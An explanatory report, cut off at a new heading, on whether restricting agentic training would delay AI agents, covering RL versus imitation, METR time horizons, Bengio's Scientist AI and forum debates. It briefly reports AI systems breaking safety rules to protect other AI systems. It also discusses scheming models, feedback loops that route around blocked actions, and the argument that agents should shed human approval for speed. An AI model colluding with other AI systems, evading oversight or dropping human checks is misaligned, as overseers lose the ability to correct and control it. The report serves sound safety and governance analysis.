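# Whether restricting agentic training would delay the emergence of AI agents

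## What would be restricted, and what counts as an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little human help between steps. A coding agent, for example, opens a software project's files, edits one, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. The agents that programmers began adopting in the second half of 2024 run on language models, which developers had begun training to do tasks as well as to predict text. Some researchers expect that agents would arrive much later if developers withheld this training on tasks. In a 2023 online discussion of *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, one participant wrote that without it "you probably don't get agents for a long time (if ever)", and another replied that simple software around a good enough predictor would produce an agent anyway.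 Who is right depends a good deal on what training developers would give up and which systems count as agents.

### How language models learn

A language model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict the next word in a passage of text. Training starts with a huge stock of existing text. An algorithm has the model predict each next word, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to make that word more likely next time. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) treats text prediction as a form of imitation, since the model learns to continue a document the way its human author did.

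Post-training is all the training that comes after text prediction. Before 2024 the AI companies spent most of their computing power on the base model. Understanding AI dates a shift toward post-training to 2024, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. It can be more imitation, using examples the developer has picked. Or it can be reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

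Suppose a function that should return the average of a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty. To teach a model by imitation, a developer shows it a correct repair, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to write that repair. With RL, the model writes its own attempts, say sixteen, and a test runs each one on an empty list. Three pass and score one, and the rest score zero. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make what the model wrote in the three successful attempts more probable, and the process repeats with the next bug. If all sixteen had failed, there would have been nothing to reinforce, so RL needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

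The score can come from human judgments instead of a test. In RL from human feedback, chatbot developers have raters pick the better of two replies, train a second model to predict those picks, and use its predictions as the scores.

### One answer or many actions

In that example the model sees the faulty function and writes one answer. If it instead gets a whole project and a complaint that the monthly report crashes, it has to list the files, open some of them, reproduce the crash, find the function, edit it and run the test. It may take thirty actions before the test passes or fails, and the training algorithm then has to determine which of them contributed to the result. *Agent Training & Reinforcement Learning*, an online survey of the field, lists this as one of the central technical problems of extending RL to agents.

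Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put the difference into two formulas. Training on single answers maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r(a)\,],$$

the average score $r$ of an answer $a$ from the model $\pi$ with weights $\theta$. Training on sequences of actions maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\,\right].$$

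The average is over whole runs of $T$ steps, $r_t$ is the reward for the model's action at step $t$ given the environment's state at that step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When $T = 1$, the sum has one term and the second formula reduces to the first. When $T$ is larger, each action changes what the model faces next, and the model usually sees only part of the state, such as a terminal's output rather than everything on the machine.

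Imitating an agent and practising as one also give different results because each step depends on the last. Understanding AI recounts that around 2009 Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network on recordings of himself playing a racing game. Ross drove well, so the recordings rarely showed a car near the edge of the track. When the network drifted a little, it faced a situation it had hardly seen, made a worse mistake, and soon drove off the track. A model that learns from its own runs encounters its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them.

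### Three restrictions

Agentic training is post-training on multi-step tasks that involve tools or an environment, either by RL or by imitating recordings of agents. A proposal to restrict it could mean at least three things, listed here from least to most strict. A multi-step RL ban prohibits only RL on sequences of actions. A full RL ban also prohibits RL on single answers. An agentic-training ban prohibits both RL of any kind and imitating recordings of agents, so the model gets no training in acting.

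| Still allowed? | Multi-step RL ban | Full RL ban | Agentic-training ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on multi-step tasks | No | No | No |
| RL on single answers, including human feedback | Yes | No | No |
| Imitation of recorded agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Imitation of ordinary written examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that runs the model in a loop with tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The multi-step RL ban would still let developers build models that reason at length about what to do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before it replies, and RL was essential to that. But its maths training can end in one answer and one score, however long the reasoning, which makes it a case of $T = 1$. A full RL ban would rule out the method that has worked so far for building such models, as well as the usual way of turning a base model into a polite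 chatbot.

A full RL ban would still allow distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Understanding AI cites a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic used its unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer who never uses RL could similarly copy some of the skill of someone else's RL-trained agent by recording its successful runs and training another model to imitate them. The agentic-training ban would prohibit this, but it would be awkward to enforce. Zhang and colleagues describe text prediction itself as the cloning of behaviour from a fixed body of text. Imitating recorded agents is much the same operation on different text, so an inspector would have to look at the data rather than the algorithm.

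None of the three bans covers scaffolds (also called harnesses), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of acting and observing. In April 2023 two popular projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a to-do list for a goal and then prompted it to work through the list one item at a time. This doesn't change the model's weights, and anyone with access to a model can do it. The participant in the 2023 discussion who expected a long wait for agents had meant to include such software under "other training schemes", but conceded that it isn't literally training. Any of the three restrictions could be extended to ban scaffolds, but that would be a rule about ordinary programs rather than training.

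### Two senses of "agent"

The definition at the top of this section is about what a system gets done. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions from computer science, the oldest from 1995, and draw out four properties that a system can have to varying degrees: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Training is only one source of these properties. *How are AI agents used* (2026) attributes autonomy to how someone configures the system. It attributes goal complexity, the ability to pursue a high-level objective over a long time, to the amount of text the model can take in at once, the memory system around it, and the model's skill at choosing steps.

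Some definitions are stricter about where an agent's competence comes from. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, finds that many authors draw on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own perception and learning. By that standard, a model that follows a carefully scripted list of steps is a poor example of an agent, even if it completes the task. This report keeps the looser definition because the practical question is when systems that do long tasks by themselves will exist.

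Another sense of the word concerns the model's disposition. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They had models build towers from simulated blocks. The models could measure each block's height only roughly, but as often as they liked. Most models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task. They didn't fully use this ability when the estimate was one step in building the tallest tower, and they did much worse, often because they took too few measurements.

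To keep disposition and ability apart, Everitt and colleagues score a model with policy $\pi$ and ability $c$ as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the model's actual result, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ is the result that full use of the model's own abilities would give. Say that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, that the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm if it tries, and that it in fact reaches 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. A clumsier model whose best is 15.5 cm, and which reaches 15.5 cm, scores 1 with a shorter tower. The correction for ability is needed because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a model that keeps failing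 may simply be unable to do the task.

A restriction could delay agents in one of these senses but not the other. A model without agentic training might tend to drift off task or give up early, but a scaffold can store the goal, restate it at every step and send the model back to work until the test passes. Such a system might complete long tasks as early as it would have without the restriction, even though the model inside it is only weakly goal-directed. Another model might pursue a task persistently and still fail because it never learned to recover from its own mistakes. In that case, the restriction would have delayed systems that complete long tasks without delaying goal-directed models.

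People who worry about AI systems working against human wishes have most reason to care about the disposition. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI to use unsafe means toward a longer-term goal. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* calls it implausible that larger models trained with text prediction and a little RL from human feedback would become schemers, meaning models that behave well only as a strategy. That claim excludes models that developers deliberately train to be agentic, which are the ones a restriction would address.

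### What "delay" means

Agents already exist in 2026, so there are two separate questions: would agents have come later if developers had withheld agentic training from the start, and would more capable agents come later if developers stopped the training now? Experiments on models without agentic training bear most directly on the first. A restriction that began today would start with trained agents on the market, recordings of their work available to imitate, and engineers who know how to do the training. In early 2023, a developer who wanted to distil a skilled language-model agent would have had little to copy.

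For either question, delay is the difference in the date at which a stated level of capability is reached:

$$D(L) = t_{\text{restricted}}(L) - t_{\text{unrestricted}}(L).$$

The level $L$ must be the same with and without the restriction, and each date is when anyone first reaches it. A company that abstains from agentic training hasn't delayed agents if a rival releases one on the original date. At most one of the two dates will be observed, so any estimate of the delay depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

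The delay can also differ between levels. Suppose a restriction lasts from January 2027 to January 2029, the missing training takes three months to add, and base models keep improving in the meantime. A level due in mid-2027 might then arrive in April 2029, almost two years late, while a level due in early 2029 might arrive in the same month, with little delay. This is an example of overhang, the unused potential that builds up while developers withhold an easy improvement and that they realise quickly once they may use it.

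### The yardstick

To compare dates one needs a scale for the level. The most common is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking out a shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a financial testing tool takes eight hours. Agents then made about eight attempts at each task, and for each agent the researchers fitted

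$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big),$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero. The fitted $h$ is therefore the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent runs for two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with that horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed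 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last figure has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Time Horizon page marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite METR used through the summer of 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

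The time horizon suits the question of delay fairly well, because METR always tests a model together with a scaffold and so measures the whole system. But it doesn't separate ability from disposition, so a restriction would shorten the horizon whether it made models less skilled or less persistent. Kwa and colleagues read through 32 failed runs by o1 and found that it had abandoned the task too early in 16 of them. In 31 failed runs by GPT-4, the most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12 cases. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the o1 failures were on harder tasks.

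Estimates of absolute horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat less for comparisons between models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human completion times and found that a plausible systematic error moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changes their doubling time by less than 10%. That is tolerable for estimating a delay, because an error that shifts both dates equally cancels out. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a restriction that cuts horizons by a factor of ten could mean quite different losses of ability at different points on the scale.

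The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for this purpose. METR's earlier suites consist of self-contained problems that a computer can score, and horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, argues from OpenAI and Google data that horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter than the benchmark figures. RL also works best where a computer can check the result, and Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. The horizon measure is therefore based largely on the tasks on which agentic training helps most, and a delay measured with it may well overstate the delay for messier work.

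## Why do some expect a restriction to delay agents, and others not?

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* concerns research on how people can supervise AI systems at tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. The stock example is an AI that runs a company. The post proposed that developers agree not to build such "AI CEOs" and aim for simpler behaviour that people can check. In the 2023 discussion of the post, a commenter objected that the danger comes from a model being smart enough to run a company, whether or not anyone gives it the job. The reply was that training matters too, and it included the prediction of a long wait for agents.

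Another participant then asked readers to imagine a perfect oracle, a system that answers every question correctly and does nothing else. Someone could connect it to programs that can act in the world, ask it for the best action toward some goal, have the programs take that action, tell the oracle what happened and ask again. The whole arrangement looks very much like an agent, even though the oracle alone isn't one.

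The advocate of restricted training had meant for developers to give up such loops as well, but the response was that other people would build agents once powerful oracles exist: "Someone will make them, even if you do not." The advocate agreed that the careful developer would go without agents for a long time while someone else had them. This does not count as a delay by the measure used here.

The original claim could still be right if the loop works badly with existing models, which are far from perfect oracles, or if few people are able and willing to build it.

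### What RL adds to prediction

The reason to expect bad loops lies in what each kind of training rewards. A base model learns by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big],$$

its average surprise at each word $x_t$ of existing text, given the words before it. Nothing the model writes can change that text, so the algorithm never favours a word for what it would cause. The simplest RL algorithm instead moves the weights in the direction

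$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here the average is over the model's own runs, $a_t$ is its action in situation $s_t$, and $R$ is the score of the whole run. Every action in a successful run gets some of the credit, including an early one that achieved nothing by itself.

Suppose that in the text a model learned from, programmers start with the error log in 20% of cases. Starting there leads to a working repair 60% of the time, compared with 10% for starting anywhere else. A model that predicted this text perfectly would also start with the log in 20% of cases, so it would repair 20% of bugs (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1). Reinforcement learning that rewards working repairs would push the model to start with the log almost always, and its repair rate would approach 60%.

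Other people doubt that a restriction would take much away, because an untrained model can retry. In the same invented example, if the predictor attempts each bug four times and keeps any repair that passes the test, the chance that at least one attempt works (pass@4) is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a test can recognise success. Four attempts would also raise the trained model's chance to 97%, and retrying stops being a practical substitute for training on a long task where one untrained run in ten thousand succeeds.

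In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a defender of non-agentic AI treated the difference between prediction and RL as a matter of degree. At one extreme is a system that takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's share price. In the defender's view, a capable system trained this way would almost certainly be a powerful agent. RL on current language models is far from that extreme, because the runs are shorter and interact less with the outside world. At the other extreme are systems scored directly on their output rather than on its effects. The defender thought this training much less likely to produce agents, though not impossible, and acknowledged that someone could still make one with a scaffold or by imitating the output of a more agentic system.

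Another participant pointed out that if society insists on some fixed ability, such as curing cancer, and the less agentic method needs more computing power to reach it, the extra computing might bring agency back. The participant knew of no way to calculate the net effect and suspected that measuring it would take experiments. A restriction could therefore look effective in a comparison of models of the same size but pointless in a comparison of equally useful models.

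### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed plan for powerful AI without agency. The paper attributes agency to three ingredients, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the range of actions open to the system, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for one outcome over another that the evidence alone doesn't dictate. A classifier that learns the true odds of cat against dog has no such preference, but it gains one if its developer makes cats count double. According to the paper, a model that has only learned the distribution of human text also lacks this preference, and chatbots become goal-directed through the instruction training and RL that come afterwards.

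Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates causal explanations of the data and gives more weight to those that are shorter and fit the data better. An inference machine then averages over those explanations to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. It learns from a fixed dataset, without feedback from the world. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same reply. Users can also ask about a hypothetical world in which the AI's answer has no effect, which removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

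Bengio and colleagues argue that, under such a restriction, a hidden agent would be at a disadvantage because each extra bit of description halves an explanation's prior probability. An explanation with ten bits of hidden agenda therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable than the same explanation without them. A critic in the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* replied that several world models might fit the data equally well but give different answers, and that a superintelligent system might pick among them without anyone noticing. The critic also doubted that a system able to form hypotheses about the whole world would fail to form any about itself.

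A mathematical version followed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper by a team under Yoshua Bengio on a predictor without goals of its own. LawZero announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper sets a condition called consequence-invariance, which means that no training signal may select a predictor for the effects of its own deployment. This excludes RL on real-world results and subtler feedback, such as saving several versions of the predictor and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors after release. The honest predictor that training aims for meets the condition. Bengio's team also considers the harder question of whether training might pass through dangerous predictors on the way there, while they still make errors.

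All of this is theory about a design that differs from a base model. Scientist AI would estimate whether a statement is true, whereas a base model estimates what a person would write. Bengio and colleagues think imitating people is a separate route to dangerous agency, because human text is full of human aims, including self-preservation, so they plan in the long term to train a new system from scratch. They also report that the methods have so far worked only on narrow theories, with networks far smaller than those of leading AI systems. No one yet knows how capable a Scientist AI would be, so the proposal can't show that the world could do without agents.

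Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn their system into an agent through the oracle loop, even inadvertently. The user asks what an agent would do to reach some goal, has a scaffold carry it out, and feeds the results into the next question. They propose a second copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous answers, along with security measures and law, to guard against this. Their system therefore leaves people a choice about agency, and whether agents are delayed depends on what people choose. *AI Safety* (2026) already pairs the predictor with an agent, in an example where an agentic scaffold proposes to install a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences.

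### Services and tools

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* gives a reason people might choose to do without general agents. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. People and other services combine them. Even AI development can be automated this way, without any single system that pursues long-term goals of its own. If services can meet most of the demand for AI, developers give up little by withholding training in open-ended action.

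Drexler's model supports the case for delay more strongly for systems with lasting goals than for systems that do long tasks, because a bounded job can still be long. A coding system that spends two hours on a bug, delivers a repair and stops would be a service in Drexler's sense, but it is also an AI agent by the definition used here. Such services could score very well on METR's time horizon.

Holden Karnofsky's 2011 distinction between tools and agents, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, has a similar difficulty. Karnofsky described a tool as software, such as Google Maps, that calculates which action would best achieve some result and then shows the calculation to the user. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky found it reassuring that programmers can nearly always separate the two steps.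 But if the calculation is the hard part and the steps separate so easily, a programmer can turn a good tool into an agent by doing little more than replacing the display with a command.

### From a perfect oracle to a real model

The oracle argument depends on the oracle being perfect. A perfect oracle knows the best action, including how to recover when something goes wrong. It can name one action, see what happens, and answer the next question, so it doesn't need to write out a complete plan. In chess, a complete plan would have to cover every reply the opponent might make.

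When a base model is prompted for the best action, it continues the text as some plausible writer would, and that writer may be mistaken or joking. The argument therefore depends on the scaffold being able to get effective actions from a model that predicts text. This premise is more likely to hold as models improve, because a better predictor can imitate an expert more accurately if the prompt makes clear that an expert is writing. It may never be certain, since what an expert would most probably write isn't always the most effective thing to do.

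Small errors also matter more in a loop. If a job takes thirty actions and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each action right 95% of the time will complete the job 21% of the time, and one that gets each right 99% of the time will complete it 74% of the time. Mistakes do less damage in real tasks, because a system can often notice and undo them, but imitation may fail to teach that skill, as with Ross's racing network.

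Some participants in the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* disagreed about whether the loop makes an agent at all. The critic observed that a network trained only to rate chess moves starts to play chess when somebody labels its output "moves", even though nothing inside the network changes. Another participant thought that training, rather than use, surely decides whether a model is an agent. A third compared this to the Chinese room thought experiment, where a whole arrangement may have a property that none of its parts has.

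Later in the exchange, one participant drew a more useful distinction between agents and oracles. Training selects a powerful agent's outputs for the results they produce, so if people try to prevent a result, the agent's outputs change to get around them. An oracle's answer depends only on what is true, so if people respond to it differently and get a different result, the oracle does nothing to correct for this. By that test, consulting an oracle once or following its advice doesn't make it a dangerous agent. However, the same participant thought that a scaffolded loop with feedback could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as RL over long tasks. If something blocks an action in such a loop, the next question includes that fact, and a good answer will be a way around the obstacle.

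### Predicting people who have goals

Text prediction might also teach agency directly, because people with goals wrote the text. Jacob Andreas argued in a 2022 paper, *Language Models as Agent Models*, that a model can predict a document better if it infers what the writer believes and wants. For example, when a programmer in a forum thread is hunting for a memory leak, their next step depends on their goal and on what earlier attempts revealed, so a model that predicts the thread well must capture some of that. A prompt can then elicit the same pattern with a new goal. Bengio and colleagues class the plain text predictor as not goal-directed, but they also describe using it this way. If the prompt includes the goal at every step, the output is a sample of what a person with that goal would have written.

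Gwern reports having thought that the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until seeing how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only on prediction, could play the part of agents. Gwern also points to Decision Transformer, which takes the idea further by training a network to act through prediction alone, without practice. The network learns to predict the actions in recorded runs, each labelled with the score it went on to earn. To make the network act well, a user supplies a high score and lets it predict what comes next.

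The Decision Transformer example depends on recordings that contained every action and its result, while ordinary text mostly contains what people chose to write down. For example, a programmer posts the solution and leaves out the forty commands that failed. A ban on agentic training would also forbid developers to add recordings of agents, the data most similar to Decision Transformer's. Imitation is therefore a good reason to expect a base model to have some skill at acting, but a weaker reason for tasks whose intermediate steps people rarely write down.

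Imitating people could produce a system more capable than a typical person. Bengio and colleagues note that a model learns from nearly all writers at once, can use tools and search, and can run as many copies that exchange information quickly. Imitation could also reproduce the unwanted parts of agency. *AI Safety* suggests that imitating human drives could explain cases in which AI systems broke safety rules to protect other AI systems, since that behaviour served no goal a user had given them. Training after text prediction might explain these cases instead, but if the imitation hypothesis is right, a ban on agentic training would remove less of the worrying disposition than its supporters hope.

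### What agents are worth

Gwern gives two reasons why tools wouldn't last even if developers preferred them, one of which is economic. Suppose an AI system needs 50 minutes for a job and a person spends another 10 minutes approving its steps. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 15 minutes, but it can never take less than 10 while the person has to approve the steps. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest remaining step limits how much a process can gain from speeding up the others. Removing the person therefore becomes more valuable as the AI improves. In Gwern's example, if human oversight accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed.

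The human may also stop contributing anything useful. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern writes, games were increasingly decided by the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but argues that the pressure toward them will always exist.

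Supporters of non-agentic AI accept much of this. Bengio and colleagues write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only way to avoid this. They hope coordination would be easier if people could get most of the benefits from a safer kind of AI.

The economic argument is about demand. Gwern expects customers to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, which they might be under a restriction. A person and an automated loop would both be using the same model, without agentic training, and if the loop ruins four jobs in five, ten minutes of a person's time is worth spending to avoid that. Customers would still want agents, and developers would still look for ways to supply them, including breaking the restriction. The argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that voluntary abstention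 would last, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a restriction would delay agents if people kept to it.

### What agency adds to learning

Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. Gwern argues that an AI that chooses what to look at, how long to compute, which data to train on and which experiments to run will outperform one that doesn't make these choices. Adaptive experiments have a similar advantage over fixed ones. A medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs, and an experimenter who chooses each measurement based on the last one can sometimes gain 50% or more in precision over one who spreads the measurements evenly.

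There is also a short proof that an agent does at least as well as a tool. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so it does as well as the tool where actions don't help and better where they do. Gwern states that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and operates long enough to make up for the losses from exploring. Both assumptions are substantial in practice. An agent that explores on a customer's live database may do expensive damage before it has learned anything.

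In this argument, "action" includes attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives more weight to some words of its input than to others, and the choice of a learning rate during training. Base models already have attention, and engineers or ordinary algorithms can pick learning rates and training data without making the resulting model an agent. None of the three restrictions would affect these things. They would remove practice at acting in an environment, and the data that only such practice produces. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than the gap between something with no "actions" at all and a full agent.

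The premise behind Gwern's argument that abstaining from RL is unstable also supports the view that a restriction would delay agents while it lasted. Gwern calls RL a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn how to control something complex. If so, a developer without RL would have to use worse methods to build systems that control things, and would get worse agents for as long as the restriction held.

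### A plan to build an agent

In the post *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argued that a tool might bring about its own conversion into an agent. When someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, one of those resources is the tool itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself. For almost any goal, then, a very good plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan needn't do this explicitly. It might have the owner consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so regularly, that the two together act as one agent.

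Commenters objected that a tool like Google Maps carries out a finite instruction, such as finding the way to Tunbridge Wells, and then stops, so it has no reason to create something that keeps going. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. Another commenter expected future tools to be developed from earlier ones that hadn't turned themselves into agents, and saw no reason for a sudden change. The argument's defenders accepted that it holds in a toy setting and that the question is how far it generalises.

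In its original form, the argument seems to generalise poorly to language models. It requires a planner that searches through possible plans, including changes to itself, and ranks them purely by how well they achieve the goal. A base model asked for a plan instead writes the kind of plan that people write. But people now write many plans that recommend using AI agents, so a base model may recommend using one for the same reason a human consultant would, even without any drive toward agency.

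Two of the comments describe a more ordinary route to agents. One said that automating any process naturally progresses from question-answerer to tool to agent. The other asked how anyone would "keep humans from making your tool AI more of an agent" when each small step seems like a good idea. A company might begin by having a person approve every command, then exempt commands that only read files, then exempt edits that a test covers, all without any training. Whether this produces a capable agent again depends on how well a model without agentic training acts when nobody is checking.

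### Delay that ends suddenly

The commenter who had objected to the discussion of AI CEOs in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* also objected to withholding training. If developers kept building larger language models without training them to act, the commenter argued, anyone who fine-tuned one (gave it some further training) could cause a catastrophe, and so could a small quirk in the model's behaviour. The commenter preferred a norm against creating models smart enough to take over the world to one about the tasks people give to models.

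This objection allows that a restriction might delay agents for years, but holds that an overhang would build up in the meantime. It assumes that adding the missing training is cheap and needs few specialists. If it took a large laboratory a year, not just anyone could do it, and there would be time to respond. The reply in the discussion was that the two norms don't compete, because a world worried and coordinated enough to adopt one would probably manage the other as well. That may be right about politics, but it doesn't address the danger that only the norm against training in acting takes hold. Models would then keep growing while the barrier to using them as agents stayed the same.

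### Where the predictions differ

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that people can measure. People who expect a restriction to delay agents should think that models without agentic training perform poorly as agents even in a good scaffold, and that the skill is slow or expensive to add. Those who expect little delay must reject at least one of these claims or think that developers won't hold back from such training.

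| What to measure | Long delay predicts | Little delay predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of an untrained model in the best available scaffold, compared with the same model after agentic training | The gap stays large or widens as models improve | The gap shrinks as models improve |
| pass@k of an untrained model on tasks that a trained model completes | Near zero at any affordable number of attempts | Close to the trained model's success rate after a modest number |
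| Goal-directedness of the two models, corrected for ability | Clearly lower without agentic training | About equal, because text already teaches the pursuit of goals |
| Cost of adding the training later | A large research effort, even for an experienced developer | A small fraction of the cost of the base model |
| Developers who could sell advisers instead of agents | Some do so and keep their customers | They lose customers or start training agents |

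Both sides could be partly right. Suppose agentic training multiplies the time horizon by five at every level of base-model ability. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so if that trend continued, base models without agentic training would reach each horizon a fixed interval later. That would be a delay, but a much shorter one than "if ever" suggests. The claim of a longer delay would be right only if the factor grew as base models improved, or if no amount of text prediction could prepare a model for some tasks.

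The result in the goal-directedness row can also differ from the others, since a scaffold may compensate for a model that tends to stop before finishing a task. Anyone who runs these comparisons now has to check the "untrained" model's pretraining data. Text collected since agents came into wide use may include records of their work, and a base model trained on those records has had some agentic training by imitation, even if its developer didn't intend it.

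## How well do models act as agents without agentic training?

The most direct test is to train copies of one base model in different ways and run them all on the same tasks in the same scaffold. Most published comparisons instead start from a model that already follows instructions. The main exception is an early experiment on GPT-4.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In March 2024 METR compared three versions of GPT-4: the base model, the version that OpenAI first released in March 2023, and the June 2023 update. Each used the same simple scaffold, which extracted commands from the model's text, ran them on a computer and added the output to the prompt. The base model's prompt also included a demonstration of an agent at work, to indicate what kind of document it was continuing.

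The 195 tasks came from 12 families. In one family the agent repaired faulty servers, in another it wrote a small web service to a specification, and in a third it had to keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down. Questions, estimates and puzzles made up about 60% of the total weight. METR allowed 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, which was meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution should need.

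The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points) and the June 2023 version on 30% (±6 points). METR got a similar gain by switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in its best scaffold, so post-training improved performance on these tasks about as much as one generation of models did. Time horizons grew about eightfold over that generation, but METR measured them on different tasks, so this is only a rough estimate of how much post-training lengthened them.

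Even 5% may overstate the base model's ability as an agent. GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, made up a fifth of the score. If METR kept the usual four options, an agent that guessed on those questions and failed everything else would also have scored 5% on average.

But METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model and thought better results were probably possible. The choice of tasks may also have widened the gap. METR kept some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a later post-trained model, had solved at least one task in them, which biases the set toward tasks that post-trained models can do.

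The two versions differed mostly in their training to follow instructions, which was done partly through RL from human feedback. This wasn't the long multi-step RL of later years, so the 25-point gap doesn't measure the effect of agentic training in the sense used here. Under a ban on agentic training, developers could still use ordinary written examples to teach a model to follow instructions and format its commands, which would probably close part of the gap. But today's agents have had far more practice at acting than the June 2023 version, and a ban would prevent that practice too.

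### What repeated attempts can recover

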